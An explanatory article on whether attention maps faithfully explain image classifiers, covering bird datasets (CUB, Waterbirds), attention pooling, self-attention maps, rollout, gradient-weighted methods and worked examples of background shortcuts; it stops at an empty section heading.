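# Attention weights as explanations of image classifiers, and reliance on the background in bird recognition

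## Image classifiers, faithful explanations and the bird datasets

An image classifier is a program that labels what a picture shows, such as the species of a bird. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples, so their code doesn't show why a picture got a particular label. Many of them compute attention weights for each picture. These are non-negative numbers, one per region, that set how much each region's features count in a weighted sum. An attention map shows the weights as a heat map over the picture, and people who build or study classifiers often present it as the reason for the label.

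Suppose an attention-based image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a gull over the sea, and its attention map highlights the bird but not the water. Someone then pastes the same gull, unchanged, in front of a forest, and the classifier labels it as a different bird. The first answer therefore depended partly on the sea, even though the attention map did not highlight it.

The case raises the questions of whether an attention map shows what the prediction depends on and how a classifier comes to depend on the scenery. A background shortcut is a learned dependence on scenery that correlates with the class in the training images but does not define it.

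### From picture to prediction

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The network's main body, called the backbone, converts this grid into a much coarser one. Each cell of the coarse grid corresponds to a region of the photograph and stores a feature vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more that training has made useful for telling the classes apart. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning, but one may happen to be higher where there is a hooked beak and another where there are ripples on water.

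A smaller component, the classification head, turns the feature vectors into an answer. It first combines them into one vector for the whole image, using either a plain average or one weighted by attention. For each class, the head then multiplies the numbers in this vector by learned coefficients and adds up the products. The sum is the class's logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k). If the gull photograph yields logits of 4 for gull, 2 for tern and 1 for sparrow, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. If the forest changes the logits to 2, 1 and 3, the prediction becomes sparrow, at 67%.

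The two main families of backbone are convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network passes small filters across the picture, computing each output from a small neighbourhood. Later layers work on the outputs of earlier ones, so the area that can affect a single feature vector grows with depth. A vision transformer first cuts the picture into square patches and converts each into a vector, or token. ViT-B/16, a common model of this kind, cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. In every layer, self-attention lets each token take in information from all the others, however far apart they are in the picture. Most vision transformers add a class token, which does not represent a patch but gathers information about the whole image. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, gives the usual reason for treating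 a transformer's attention weights as explanations, which is that they directly represent the interactions between tokens. One popular map shows how much weight the class token gives each patch in the last layer.

The difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers matters when reading a heat map. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* that the design of a convolutional network ties each feature vector to the part of the picture at the same location. A vision transformer has no such tie in its design, though it can learn one. In both cases, a bright spot on the gull means that the vector stored there received a large weight, but that vector may also contain information from pixels outside the gull.

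### Faithfulness, alignment and plausibility

Checking a map requires some measure of dependence that does not come from the map itself. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, take the obvious one. A visual cue *q*, such as the background, is evidence for class *c* if removing the cue lowers that class's logit:

Δ_q(x) = z_c(x) − z_c(x without q)

In the gull example, removing the sea lowered the logit from 4 to 2, so Δ was 2. Δ can be positive even if the predicted label doesn't change. If the logit had fallen only to 3.5 and the others had not changed, the classifier would still have answered gull, and it would still have been using the sea. Wang and Lu apply the measure to composite bird pictures, keeping the bird fixed and removing or replacing only the background.

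Measuring the drop in one logit can exaggerate a cue's effect on the choice between classes, because softmax probabilities do not change when every logit falls by the same amount. For classifiers with two classes, Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, measures the change in the difference between the two logits, which is unaffected when both shift equally.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation shows what the model's prediction depends on. Alignment is the degree to which an attention map covers the object or part that people consider relevant. The gull map has high alignment because it covers the bird, but low faithfulness because it omits the sea. A map for the same classifier that highlighted both the gull and the waves would be less aligned but more faithful, and an engineer looking for a background shortcut would much prefer it.

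Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, also distinguish alignment from faithfulness and warn that alignment does not guarantee faithfulness. They measure alignment by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the map and a hand-checked outline of the object, divided by the total area the two cover. They define faithfulness as the degree to which a model's attention influences its decision, which is a little weaker than the definition above. In the gull example, the weights on the bird may strongly influence the answer, but the map is still misleading because something it leaves dark also influences the answer.

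Experiments on real models support the distinction between a heat map's alignment with the object and its faithfulness to the model. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) compared several classifiers on photographs with object outlines. The researchers drew heat maps with Grad-CAM, which uses the rate at which a logit changes with the internal features. On average, the maps covered the objects about equally well for all the models, but when the researchers added noise to the pictures, the models differed widely in how sensitive they were to the object itself. This is evidence against using alignment as a stand-in for faithfulness, but Grad-CAM heat maps are not attention weights, so it doesn't settle whether the same is true of attention maps. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to attention maps in *Metonymy in vision models undermines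 attention-based interpretability*. They found that a map can sit squarely on the correct part of a bird while the features stored there carry information from its other parts.

A third property, plausibility, is how convincing a person finds the explanation. It often accompanies alignment, since most people hope to see the bird highlighted, but it depends on the viewer, whereas alignment is scored against a fixed outline. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They wrote about language software, but their argument also applies to images, so human ratings of these explanations measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

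Showing that people work better with the explanations does not prove that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

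The same paper advises against testing faithfulness with labels that people supply, since these record what the model *should* use. For example, comparing a map with an outline of a bird can show that the map covers the bird, but not that the prediction depends on the bird. The outline provides evidence about faithfulness only when an experimenter uses it to change the picture, as in the swap of a sea background for forest.

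Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, which means that there is nearly always an input on which it fails to match the model's behavior. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. Heat maps give each region a single number, so they suit a model in which regions affect the answer independently. If the sea raises the gull's logit only when a white bird is in front of it, no single number for the sea is fully accurate. Researchers also have to measure faithfulness indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, notes that the available proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary with the task and the model.

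### The CUB photographs

Much of the work on these questions uses birds, and most of that uses CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues, who describe the dataset in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, took the species names from an online field guide, searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for each, and had several paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk check every image. The official split has 5,994 photographs for training, about 30 per species, and 5,794 for testing.

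The annotations are unusually detailed. For each photograph, five workers marked the positions of 15 body parts, such as the beak, and noted which were visible. The dataset records the median position of each part. Workers also answered questions that yield 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, nearly all about the colour, pattern or shape of a part. Belly colour accounts for 15 of the attributes. The dataset also comes with segmentation masks, which assign every pixel to the bird or to the background.

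Wah and colleagues intended their annotations for work on part detectors and crowdsourcing, but the annotations also suit the study of explanations well. With a mask, researchers can measure how closely a heat map aligns with the bird. *AIM* (2025), a paper on training classifiers to mask out irrelevant regions, scores its heat maps against the CUB masks. Experimenters can also use a mask to replace the background without changing the bird. The part positions and attributes allow finer checks. If a classifier detects a black bill, for example, its map should mark the bill and not the legs. The attribute labels call for some caution, however, because Wah and colleagues acknowledge that these labels contain more errors and more personal judgement than the species labels.

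The background also helps a classifier identify birds, because species keep to their habitats. Many sparrows look so alike that expert birdwatchers struggle to tell them apart, while photographs of a single species vary in pose, lighting and background. With 30 training examples, a network may learn to detect reeds in the background more easily than a stripe above the bird's eye.

Caltech, which hosts the CUB dataset, warns that some of the photographs also appear in ImageNet, the large collection on which many backbones are pretrained. Pretraining may therefore have included some of the CUB test images, which could inflate a network's accuracy.

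### Waterbirds and Waterbird200

In ordinary CUB photographs, nobody controls how closely the background correlates with the species. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a version that controls this correlation. They divided the 200 species into waterbirds, which are seabirds (such as gulls, terns, pelicans and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes), and landbirds, which are all the others. They used the segmentation masks to cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. Water scenes show the ocean or a natural lake, and land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear against the matching background and 5% against the other.

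Two classes and two kinds of scenery make four groups. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a network's internal features, lists their sizes:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |

A rule that ignores the bird and classifies by the background alone labels 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) correctly. Sagawa and colleagues divided each class in the test set evenly between land and water backgrounds, so the rule gets half of the test images right and every image in the two mismatched groups wrong.

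Average accuracy can hide this failure, especially because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group in their test average by its share of the training set. The scenery rule still scores 95% under that weighting. They therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and background where the model does worst. The rule scores zero on this measure. A standard network in their experiments reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) use the measure slightly differently in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, where they pick the hardest group by its rarity in training, for example waterbirds on land.

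A low worst-group score does not by itself prove a background shortcut. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one in the training set, so a network that generally favours "landbird" would also do badly on waterbirds on land. Comparing accuracy on waterbirds on land with accuracy on waterbirds on water comes closer to isolating the effect of the background.

In their 2023 study of masking, Aniraj and colleagues used the same pictures for a second test. They trained classifiers to name all 200 species from the original CUB photographs, then tested them on the Waterbirds composites, which show the same species against new backgrounds. They call this test Waterbird200 in their 2025 paper. The accuracy of one convolutional network fell from 88.0% on the ordinary test photographs to 66.0% on the composites.

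Sagawa and colleagues built a link between class and background into the Waterbirds training set and chose its strength. A classifier tested on Waterbird200 has trained on ordinary photographs, so any background shortcut it has comes from the habitats in which people photographed the birds. This makes Waterbird200 a more natural test, but its results are harder to interpret. Many waterbirds in its composite images still have water behind them, so their background is new but not misleading. Cutting and pasting can also leave unnatural edges around a bird, so a drop in accuracy may be partly due to those edges rather than the loss of the familiar habitat.

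## How attention weights over regions are computed and drawn as maps

The term "attention map" refers to the results of several calculations, so two maps of the same bird photograph can differ even when they come from the same classifier. The simplest calculation is attention pooling, which takes a weighted average of the region features instead of a plain one.

### Attention pooling

Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed the version that later work builds on. They had medical images in mind. A tissue slide carries a single diagnosis, but only some of its patches may show the disease, and usually nobody has marked which. Classifiers of the time combined the patches by a fixed rule, such as taking the average or the maximum. Ilse and colleagues replaced the rule with a small network that learns from the image labels along with everything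 else. It first gives each region a score:

s_i = w · tanh(V h_i)

Here h_i is the feature vector of region *i*, V is a learned matrix and w a learned vector. The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The weights are positive and sum to 1. The classifier uses them to average the region features, and in the simplest case a linear head computes each class's logit from the result:

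h̄ = Σ_i a_i h_i  and  z_c = u_c · h̄ + b_c

The vector u_c holds the learned coefficients for class *c*, and b_c is a constant. Averaging first and multiplying by the coefficients afterwards gives the same logit as doing it the other way round, so the logit is also a sum over regions of weight times evidence:

z_c = Σ_i a_i e_ic, where e_ic = u_c · h_i + b_c

Suppose the three regions of a photograph show a gull's head, its wing and a patch of sea, and their scores are 2, 1 and 0. Dividing the exponentials of the scores (7.39, 2.72 and 1) by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the regions' evidence for "gull" is 4, 3 and 1, multiplying by the weights gives contributions of 2.7, 0.7 and 0.1, which add up to a logit of 3.5. The attention map shows only the weights, not the evidence, so the head is bright, the wing is dimmer and the sea is almost dark.

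Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same three weights as scores of 2, 1 and 0. A bright region therefore scored higher than other regions in the same photograph, and brightness cannot be compared across photographs.

Ilse and colleagues also offered a gated version. They worried that tanh could not express complicated relations because it is nearly linear for small inputs, so they multiplied its output, element by element, by a second learned function of h_i with values between 0 and 1. The softmax and the weighted sum stay the same.

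In both versions the classes share one set of weights. A classifier of 200 species then has one map per photograph, whichever species a user asks about. *A deep multiple instance learning approach based on coarse labels* (2025), a paper on land-cover mapping, gives each class its own attention layer instead. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, use class-specific weights for segments of bird photographs. Leaving out some learned constants, their calculation is:

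s_ic = w_c · tanh(V h_i),  a_ic = exp(s_ic) / Σ_j exp(s_jc),  z_c = Σ_i a_ic e_ic

If the scores for "tern" in the example were 0, 1 and 2, the weights for that class would be 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The classifier would then have one map for "gull" with a bright head and another for "tern" with a bright sea.

Eisenberg and colleagues divide the scores by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature of 0.5 would raise the weight of the gull's head from 0.67 to 0.87, so the contrast in a map depends partly on the temperature chosen. In their own heat maps, they colour each segment by its contribution to the predicted class, without the constant b_c, rather than by its attention weight. They normally set negative contributions to zero.

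Attention pooling is still used, often on top of a large pretrained backbone with fixed parameters. A 2025 paper on two-stage transformers by Aniraj and colleagues lists several recent methods of this kind under the name "attentive probing".

### Self-attention and the class token

A vision transformer calculates attention weights inside the backbone, in every layer. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, took the mechanism from language models and applied it to a sequence of image patches plus a class token. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token *i* gives token *j* depends on how well the query of *i* matches the key of *j*, and token *i* then receives a weighted sum of all the values:

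A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)  and  o_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. As in attention pooling, a softmax turns scores into the weights of a weighted sum, but each token has its own weights over all the tokens, including itself. The weights form a square matrix A with one row per receiving token, and each row sums to 1.

Each layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned matrices. ViT-Base, the smallest of the three models that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe, has 12 layers of 12 heads. Its token vectors contain 768 numbers, so each head works with 64. The layer joins the heads' outputs, multiplies them by another learned matrix and adds the result to the token's previous vector. This addition is called a residual connection. A small feed-forward network then processes each token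 separately, also with a residual connection. After the last layer, the classification head takes only the class token as input.

This is why the maps show the class token's row in the last layer. Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, describe the usual steps. For an image cut into 196 patches, the row has 197 weights. They drop the class token's weight on itself and arrange the other 196 in a 14 by 14 grid. *Prior Knowledge-Guided Attention in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2022) enlarges the grid to fit over the image by copying each weight across its patch. Many published maps show soft blobs because they use smoother interpolation, but the network computed only one number per patch.

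*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) prompted much of the interest in these maps. Caron and colleagues trained transformers without labels using DINO, a method in which one network learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself on different crops of a picture. The last-layer maps outlined objects well, and different heads picked out different objects or parts. To measure how well the maps matched objects, they kept the patches that held 60% of a map's weight and compared them with hand-drawn object outlines. With the best head, the overlap was 45.9% for DINO and 27.3% for the same architecture trained on labels, compared with 22.0% for a random baseline. These figures measure alignment with objects and cannot show that the maps explain a class prediction, since the DINO network had learned no classes.

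The map omits the class token's weight on itself, which can be the largest weight of all. *Beyond [cls]* (2024) studied masked autoencoders, transformers pretrained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, and found that their class token gives most of its weight to itself. Fine-tuning the network for classification increased that share. The weights on the patches were also nearly uniform. If software stretches such weights over the full colour scale, the map can seem to single out certain patches even though the class token took little from any of them.

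A reader usually wants one map rather than twelve, so the heads have to be combined. Suppose one head puts 0.60 of its weight on a gull's beak and the other eleven put 0.005 there, which is about what uniform weights would give. The average is 0.055, which hides most of the one head's focus on the beak. Dallain and colleagues take the maximum over the heads at each patch, which keeps the 0.60 but would also keep a stray peak from a head that barely affects the answer. In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) object to averaging because heads with flat maps dilute those with strong ones. Before combining the heads, they discard all values in each head that do not exceed that head's mean by a chosen number of standard deviations.

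The earlier layers are a bigger omission. ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches calculates 144 attention matrices per picture, about 5.6 million weights, and the usual map uses only one row from each of the last layer's twelve matrices. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found heads that spread their attention over most of the image even in the lowest layers, so patch tokens exchange information long before the class token's final weighted sum. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023) tests how much these exchanges matter by measuring how well the correct class can be identified from the patch tokens in the last layer. Setting all the weights between different patches to zero reduced the mean score from 60.73% to 0.12%, while cutting the attention between the patches and the class token left it unchanged. The patches therefore build up information about the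 class by attending to one another, and a class-token map leaves those weights out. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) calls the class token's map noisy and analyses all the heads of several pretrained networks instead.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which includes the earlier layers. It treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one token to another, and follows these proportions from the last layer back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema worked with language models, but the calculation is the same for image patches.

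The residual connection has to be part of this, because a token keeps its old vector as well as receiving new material. If W is a layer's attention matrix, averaged over the heads, the layer turns the token vectors X into roughly X + WX, or (I + W)X, where I is the identity matrix. The rows of I + W sum to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve them. The rollout is the product of the resulting matrices over all L layers:

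A_l = 0.5 W_l + 0.5 I  and  R = A_L ⋯ A_2 A_1

Suppose a network has two layers and three tokens: the class token, a bird patch and a sea patch. In layer 1, the bird patch gives 0.2 of its weight to itself and 0.8 to the sea patch, while each of the other two tokens attends only to itself. In layer 2, the class token gives 0.9 of its weight to the bird patch and 0.1 to the sea patch. The usual last-layer map would therefore put 90% of the weight on the bird and 10% on the sea.

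With the residual connection added, the bird patch's row in layer 1 becomes 0.6 for itself and 0.4 for the sea. The class token's row in layer 2 becomes 0.5 for itself, 0.45 for the bird and 0.05 for the sea. Each route from the class token back to the input has a weight, which is the product of the weights along it:

| Route from the class token back to the input | Weight |
|---|---:|
| Bird token, then bird patch | 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 |
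| Bird token, then sea patch | 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 |
| Sea token, then sea patch | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 |
| Class token throughout | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 |

The bird's total is 0.27 and the sea's is 0.18 + 0.05 = 0.23. Excluding the class token's own share, the rollout map shows 54% bird and 46% sea. Most of the sea's share came through the bird token, so it appeared as bird in the last-layer map.

Rollout gets this from attention weights alone, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that it rests on many simplifying assumptions. It leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and it gives the residual connection half the weight in every layer, whatever the actual sizes of the residual and attention output vectors. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the largest flow that can reach each input token. The computation it needs grows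 with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the second power for rollout, so it requires a lot of computation for images with 197 tokens.

### Weighting attention by gradients

A rollout map is the same whichever class a user asks about. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) raised this objection in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, and also noted that rollout cannot distinguish a patch that supports a class from one that counts against it. The remedy is to use the gradient of the class's logit with respect to each attention weight, which is the rate at which the logit would change if that weight alone increased slightly.

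Their first method combined these gradients with relevance scores, which a separate set of rules passes back from the logit through every layer. A simpler version followed in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), by the same three researchers. It multiplies every attention weight by its gradient, replaces negative products with zero and averages over the heads:

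Ā = mean over heads of max(0, ∇A ⊙ A)

The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication, and ∇A holds the gradients for the chosen class. The method combines the layers by starting with R equal to the identity matrix and replacing R with R + ĀR at each layer in turn. The class token's row of the final R gives the map.

Suppose one head gives a patch of sea a weight of 0.3, and the gradient of this weight is 2 for the "gull" logit and −1 for the "sparrow" logit. The products are 0.6 and −0.3. The method removes negative products, so the patch appears in the gull map but not in the sparrow map, and the sparrow map cannot show that the sea counted against "sparrow". The gradient also describes only the effect of a very small change in the weight, not the effect of removing the sea from the image.

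The gradients also change how much each head contributes to the average. A head whose weights hardly affect the chosen logit has gradients near zero, so it adds little even if its own map is sharply peaked. Ayyar and colleagues use gradients in the same way for the class-specific version of their filtered map, but they keep the heads separate until the end.

### How Grad-CAM differs from attention

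Grad-CAM also uses gradients and also produces a heat map for a chosen class, but it needs no attention weights. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks. Write f_ik for the *k*-th number in the feature vector at location *i*. The method averages the gradient of the class's logit over all N locations to obtain one coefficient per feature, and then adds up the features at each location with these coefficients:

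α_kc = (1/N) Σ_i ∂z_c/∂f_ik  and  M_ic = max(0, Σ_k α_kc f_ik)

For example, two features might have coefficients 0.5 and −1. A location with feature values 3 and 1 then gets 0.5 on the map. A location with values 1 and 2 would get −1.5, which the method replaces with 0.

The coefficients α belong to features rather than regions and can be negative. A user computes them after the network has reached its answer, whereas the network itself multiplies a region's features by an attention weight when computing the logit. If a network takes a plain average of its region features and applies a linear head, the sum inside the brackets in Grad-CAM is proportional to each location's contribution to the logit, as described above, apart from the constant b_c.

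Many papers nevertheless call all such heat maps "attention". Selvaraju and colleagues do so when describing a test of how well different maps locate objects, although they also stress that Grad-CAM can locate objects in models without attention. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "attention" in a title which calculation a paper used. Some methods are hybrids, such as one that Chefer and colleagues used for comparison, which applies Grad-CAM to a transformer's last attention layer, using the heads' maps in place of the features.

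The older methods are still used alongside newer variants. The breast-scan study *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared seven methods in 2026. Last-layer attention and attention rollout give one map for all classes, while the other five give a map for each class. Three of those five combine attention with gradients. The other two are Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies features by their gradients at each location instead of averaging the gradients first. The researchers argue that a fair comparison must keep class-specific and class-independent maps separate, so they also made class-independent versions of the gradient methods by averaging their maps over the classes.

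### Part attention in PDiscoFormer

Each map so far shows a single quantity across the picture. Part attention produces several maps per photograph, one for each part of the object. *PDiscoFormer* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2024) presents a classifier that learns to find such parts with only species names as labels. It uses a fixed number K of parts, for example 8, plus one for the background.

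Each part has a prototype, a learned vector that stays the same for every image and every class. A vision transformer pretrained without labels computes the patch features, and the model measures the distance from each patch's feature vector h_i to each prototype p_k. A softmax over the parts turns the distances into weights:

a_ik = exp(−‖h_i − p_k‖² + γ_k) / Σ_m exp(−‖h_i − p_m‖² + γ_m)

The γ terms are random noise drawn from a Gumbel distribution. This noise and one of the training penalties push each patch towards a single part.

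If the squared distances from one patch to the prototypes for head, wing and background are 1, 2 and 3, the weights without the noise are again 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Here they divide one patch among three parts, whereas in attention pooling they divided a total of 1 among three regions. Because the regions in PDiscoFormer don't compete with one another, a wing that fills half the picture can have a weight near 1 at every patch it covers.

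For each part, the model multiplies the patch features by that part's weights, adds them up, divides by the number of patches and rescales the result. One linear classifier, shared by all the parts, turns each part's vector into a logit for every species. The model averages these logits over the K parts to get its final answer, leaving out the background, which also has a map.

Aniraj and colleagues add penalties during training because species labels alone would not force the maps to follow recognisable parts. One penalty pushes the part vectors to differ, and another penalises maps that don't move with the picture when the researchers shift, rotate or scale it. Every part must appear in each batch of training images, and the background must appear in every image, preferably near the edges. The researchers also drop whole parts at random during training so that the classifier cannot rely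 on only one.

PDiscoFormer differs from earlier part-discovery methods mainly in its penalty on shape. The earlier methods required parts to be small and compact, while PDiscoFormer penalises differences in weight between neighbouring patches (the total variation of the map), which favours a few connected pieces of any size. On CUB, it reached 89.1% accuracy with 4 parts and 88.7% with 16. When Aniraj and colleagues gave an earlier method, PDiscoNet, a transformer backbone as well, its accuracy fell from 88.6% with 4 parts to 84.0% with 16. With 16 parts, PDiscoFormer's parts also matched the annotated body parts better than PDiscoNet's, scoring 73.4% against 68.6% on normalised mutual information, a measure of agreement between two groupings.

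Because the prototypes are shared, a person can look through a few dozen photographs, see that part 3 repeatedly marks the head, and interpret its map as showing the head in new photographs. A patch of sea that the model assigns wholly to the background has no term of its own in any species' logit. The sea can still influence the answer if the transformer has already mixed information about it into the features of the bird patches.

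## Why a region's weight can differ from its effect on the prediction

In the simplest attention classifiers, a region's contribution to a logit is its weight times its evidence, but the attention map shows only the weight. A bright region can therefore have little effect on the prediction, or even count against it. Suppose that a classifier of this kind divides a gull photograph into three regions, with these values for the class "gull":

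| Region | Weight | Evidence | Contribution | Logit without the region |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Head | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 4.8 |
| Wing | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Water | 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.875 |

The contributions add up to a logit of 1.9. The last column comes from removing one region and renormalising, which means dividing the remaining weights by their sum so that they total 1. Without the head, the wing's weight becomes 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and the water's becomes 0.4, so the logit is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8.

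The attention map is brightest on the head, even though the head lowers the "gull" logit. It is darkest on the water, although removing the water lowers that logit more than removing the wing does. Someone looking at the map would probably conclude that the classifier recognised the gull by its head, and would not suspect a background shortcut.

The wing and the water contribute equally, but removing them has slightly different effects (drops of 0.9 and 1.025) because renormalising hands the removed weight to the other regions. If z is the logit, a_i the weight of region *i* and e_i its evidence, the drop is:

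z − z(without i) = a_i (e_i − z) / (1 − a_i)

The effect of removing a region this way therefore depends on how far its evidence is above or below the logit, which is the weighted average of the evidence across regions. If a region's evidence equals the logit, removing it does not change the logit, however large its weight.

### Attention weights have no sign

Softmax makes every weight positive, so a region can have a high weight whether it supports the class or opposes it. Training can easily produce high weights on opposing regions, because in ordinary attention pooling all the classes share one set of weights. A bird's head helps to tell many species apart, so a network may learn to give it a high weight even in a photograph of a gull whose head looks more like a tern's. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) describes the same pattern in sentiment classifiers, which gave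 high weights to both favourable and unfavourable words.

*Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* (2024), a paper on images of tissue slides, notes that a high attention score can mark a patch with strong evidence either for or against the diagnosis. It describes an additive alternative, in which each patch gets its own positive or negative score and the scores add up to the prediction.

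*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes another correction, which multiplies each weight by the length of the vector it applies to, because a large weight on a very short vector adds little to the sum. This leaves the sign problem in place, since neither weights nor lengths can be negative.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often explanations are wrong about the direction of a feature's effect. For each input, they removed the feature with the largest explanation weight, ignoring its sign, and recorded the change in the probability of the model's original answer. If the weight is positive, the probability should fall, so they count a rise as a violation. The map in the gull example would fail this test unless the other classes' logits rose as much as the gull's.

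They tested nine explanation methods on eight models and nine datasets. Seven of the datasets consist of text, and the other two, VQA 2.0 and GQA, consist of questions about photographs. Six of the models have a simple attention layer. The remaining two are transformers, which answered only the questions about photographs. Liu and colleagues removed features in three ways (deleting them, setting their attention to zero, or replacing them with a blank) and averaged the results. These are the violation rates for some of the methods:

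| Explanation | Simple attention layer | Transformers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention weights | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Weights times vector length | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Attention rollout | not applicable | 43.4% |
| Weights times gradients | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Weights times gradients, all layers | not applicable | 21.2% |

In the transformers, the plain weights did hardly better than random ones. Multiplying them by gradients helped a great deal, and the gull example shows why. With attention pooling and a linear head, the gradient of a logit with respect to a region's weight equals the region's evidence, so weight times gradient exactly equals the region's contribution, including its sign. This equality doesn't hold in deeper networks, and violations remain.

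Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the sign of the gradients, but in their results the size helped about as much. On VQA 2.0, the weights alone had a violation rate of 40%. Using only the signs of the gradients lowered it to 27%, using only their sizes lowered it to 25%, and using the full gradients lowered it to 6%. Size doesn't show whether a region supports or opposes the prediction, so it must have helped by changing which region ranked highest.

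Other tests of faithfulness can miss this problem. On two of the models that answer questions about photographs, the plain weights did well on tests that remove many features at once, despite a violation rate of about 40%. Liu and colleagues suggest that these tests hide wrong signs among the top-ranked features because they also remove lower-ranked features, whose signs are more often right. None of their models is a plain image classifier, so these percentages do not show how often a bird classifier's map would have the wrong sign.

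### Different weights can give the same output

Weights of 0.424 for the head, 0.566 for the wing and 0.01 for the water would also give the photograph a "gull" logit of 1.9, but the map would show almost no attention on the water.

These weights preserve only one logit. The logits for "tern" and "sparrow" would probably change, because the regions contain different evidence for those classes. But if two regions have identical features, moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the logit of any class. For example, two identical patches of open sea have the same combined effect whether their weights are 0.15 and 0.05 or 0.05 and 0.15. Photographs contain many nearly identical patches of sky, water or plumage. The combined weight of such patches is more informative than a difference in their brightness on the attention map, which is weak evidence that one matters more than the other.

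Researchers on transformers have made this precise. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) calls the attention weights A of a head identifiable if no other weights produce the same output. Let T be a matrix with one row per token, holding the vectors that the head adds up. The weights are not identifiable if some non-zero change Ã has no effect on the output:

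(A + Ã)T = AT, which means that ÃT = 0

The paper also requires that the network's queries and keys could produce the changed weights, which rules out some alternatives. Without that requirement, each row of Ã can vary in as many independent directions as the number of tokens minus the rank of T. According to *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024), the weights are not unique whenever there are more tokens than numbers in a value vector. ViT-Base meets this condition, with 197 tokens and 64 numbers per head, which leaves at least 133 directions, or 132 if the weights must still sum to 1.

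*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proposes a remedy called effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. The remaining values can be negative and need not sum to 1, which *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* argues makes them hard to interpret. They also don't show whether a region counted for or against "gull". The subtraction doesn't take the class into account, so a negative value does not mean that the region counted against it.

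### The dispute in language research

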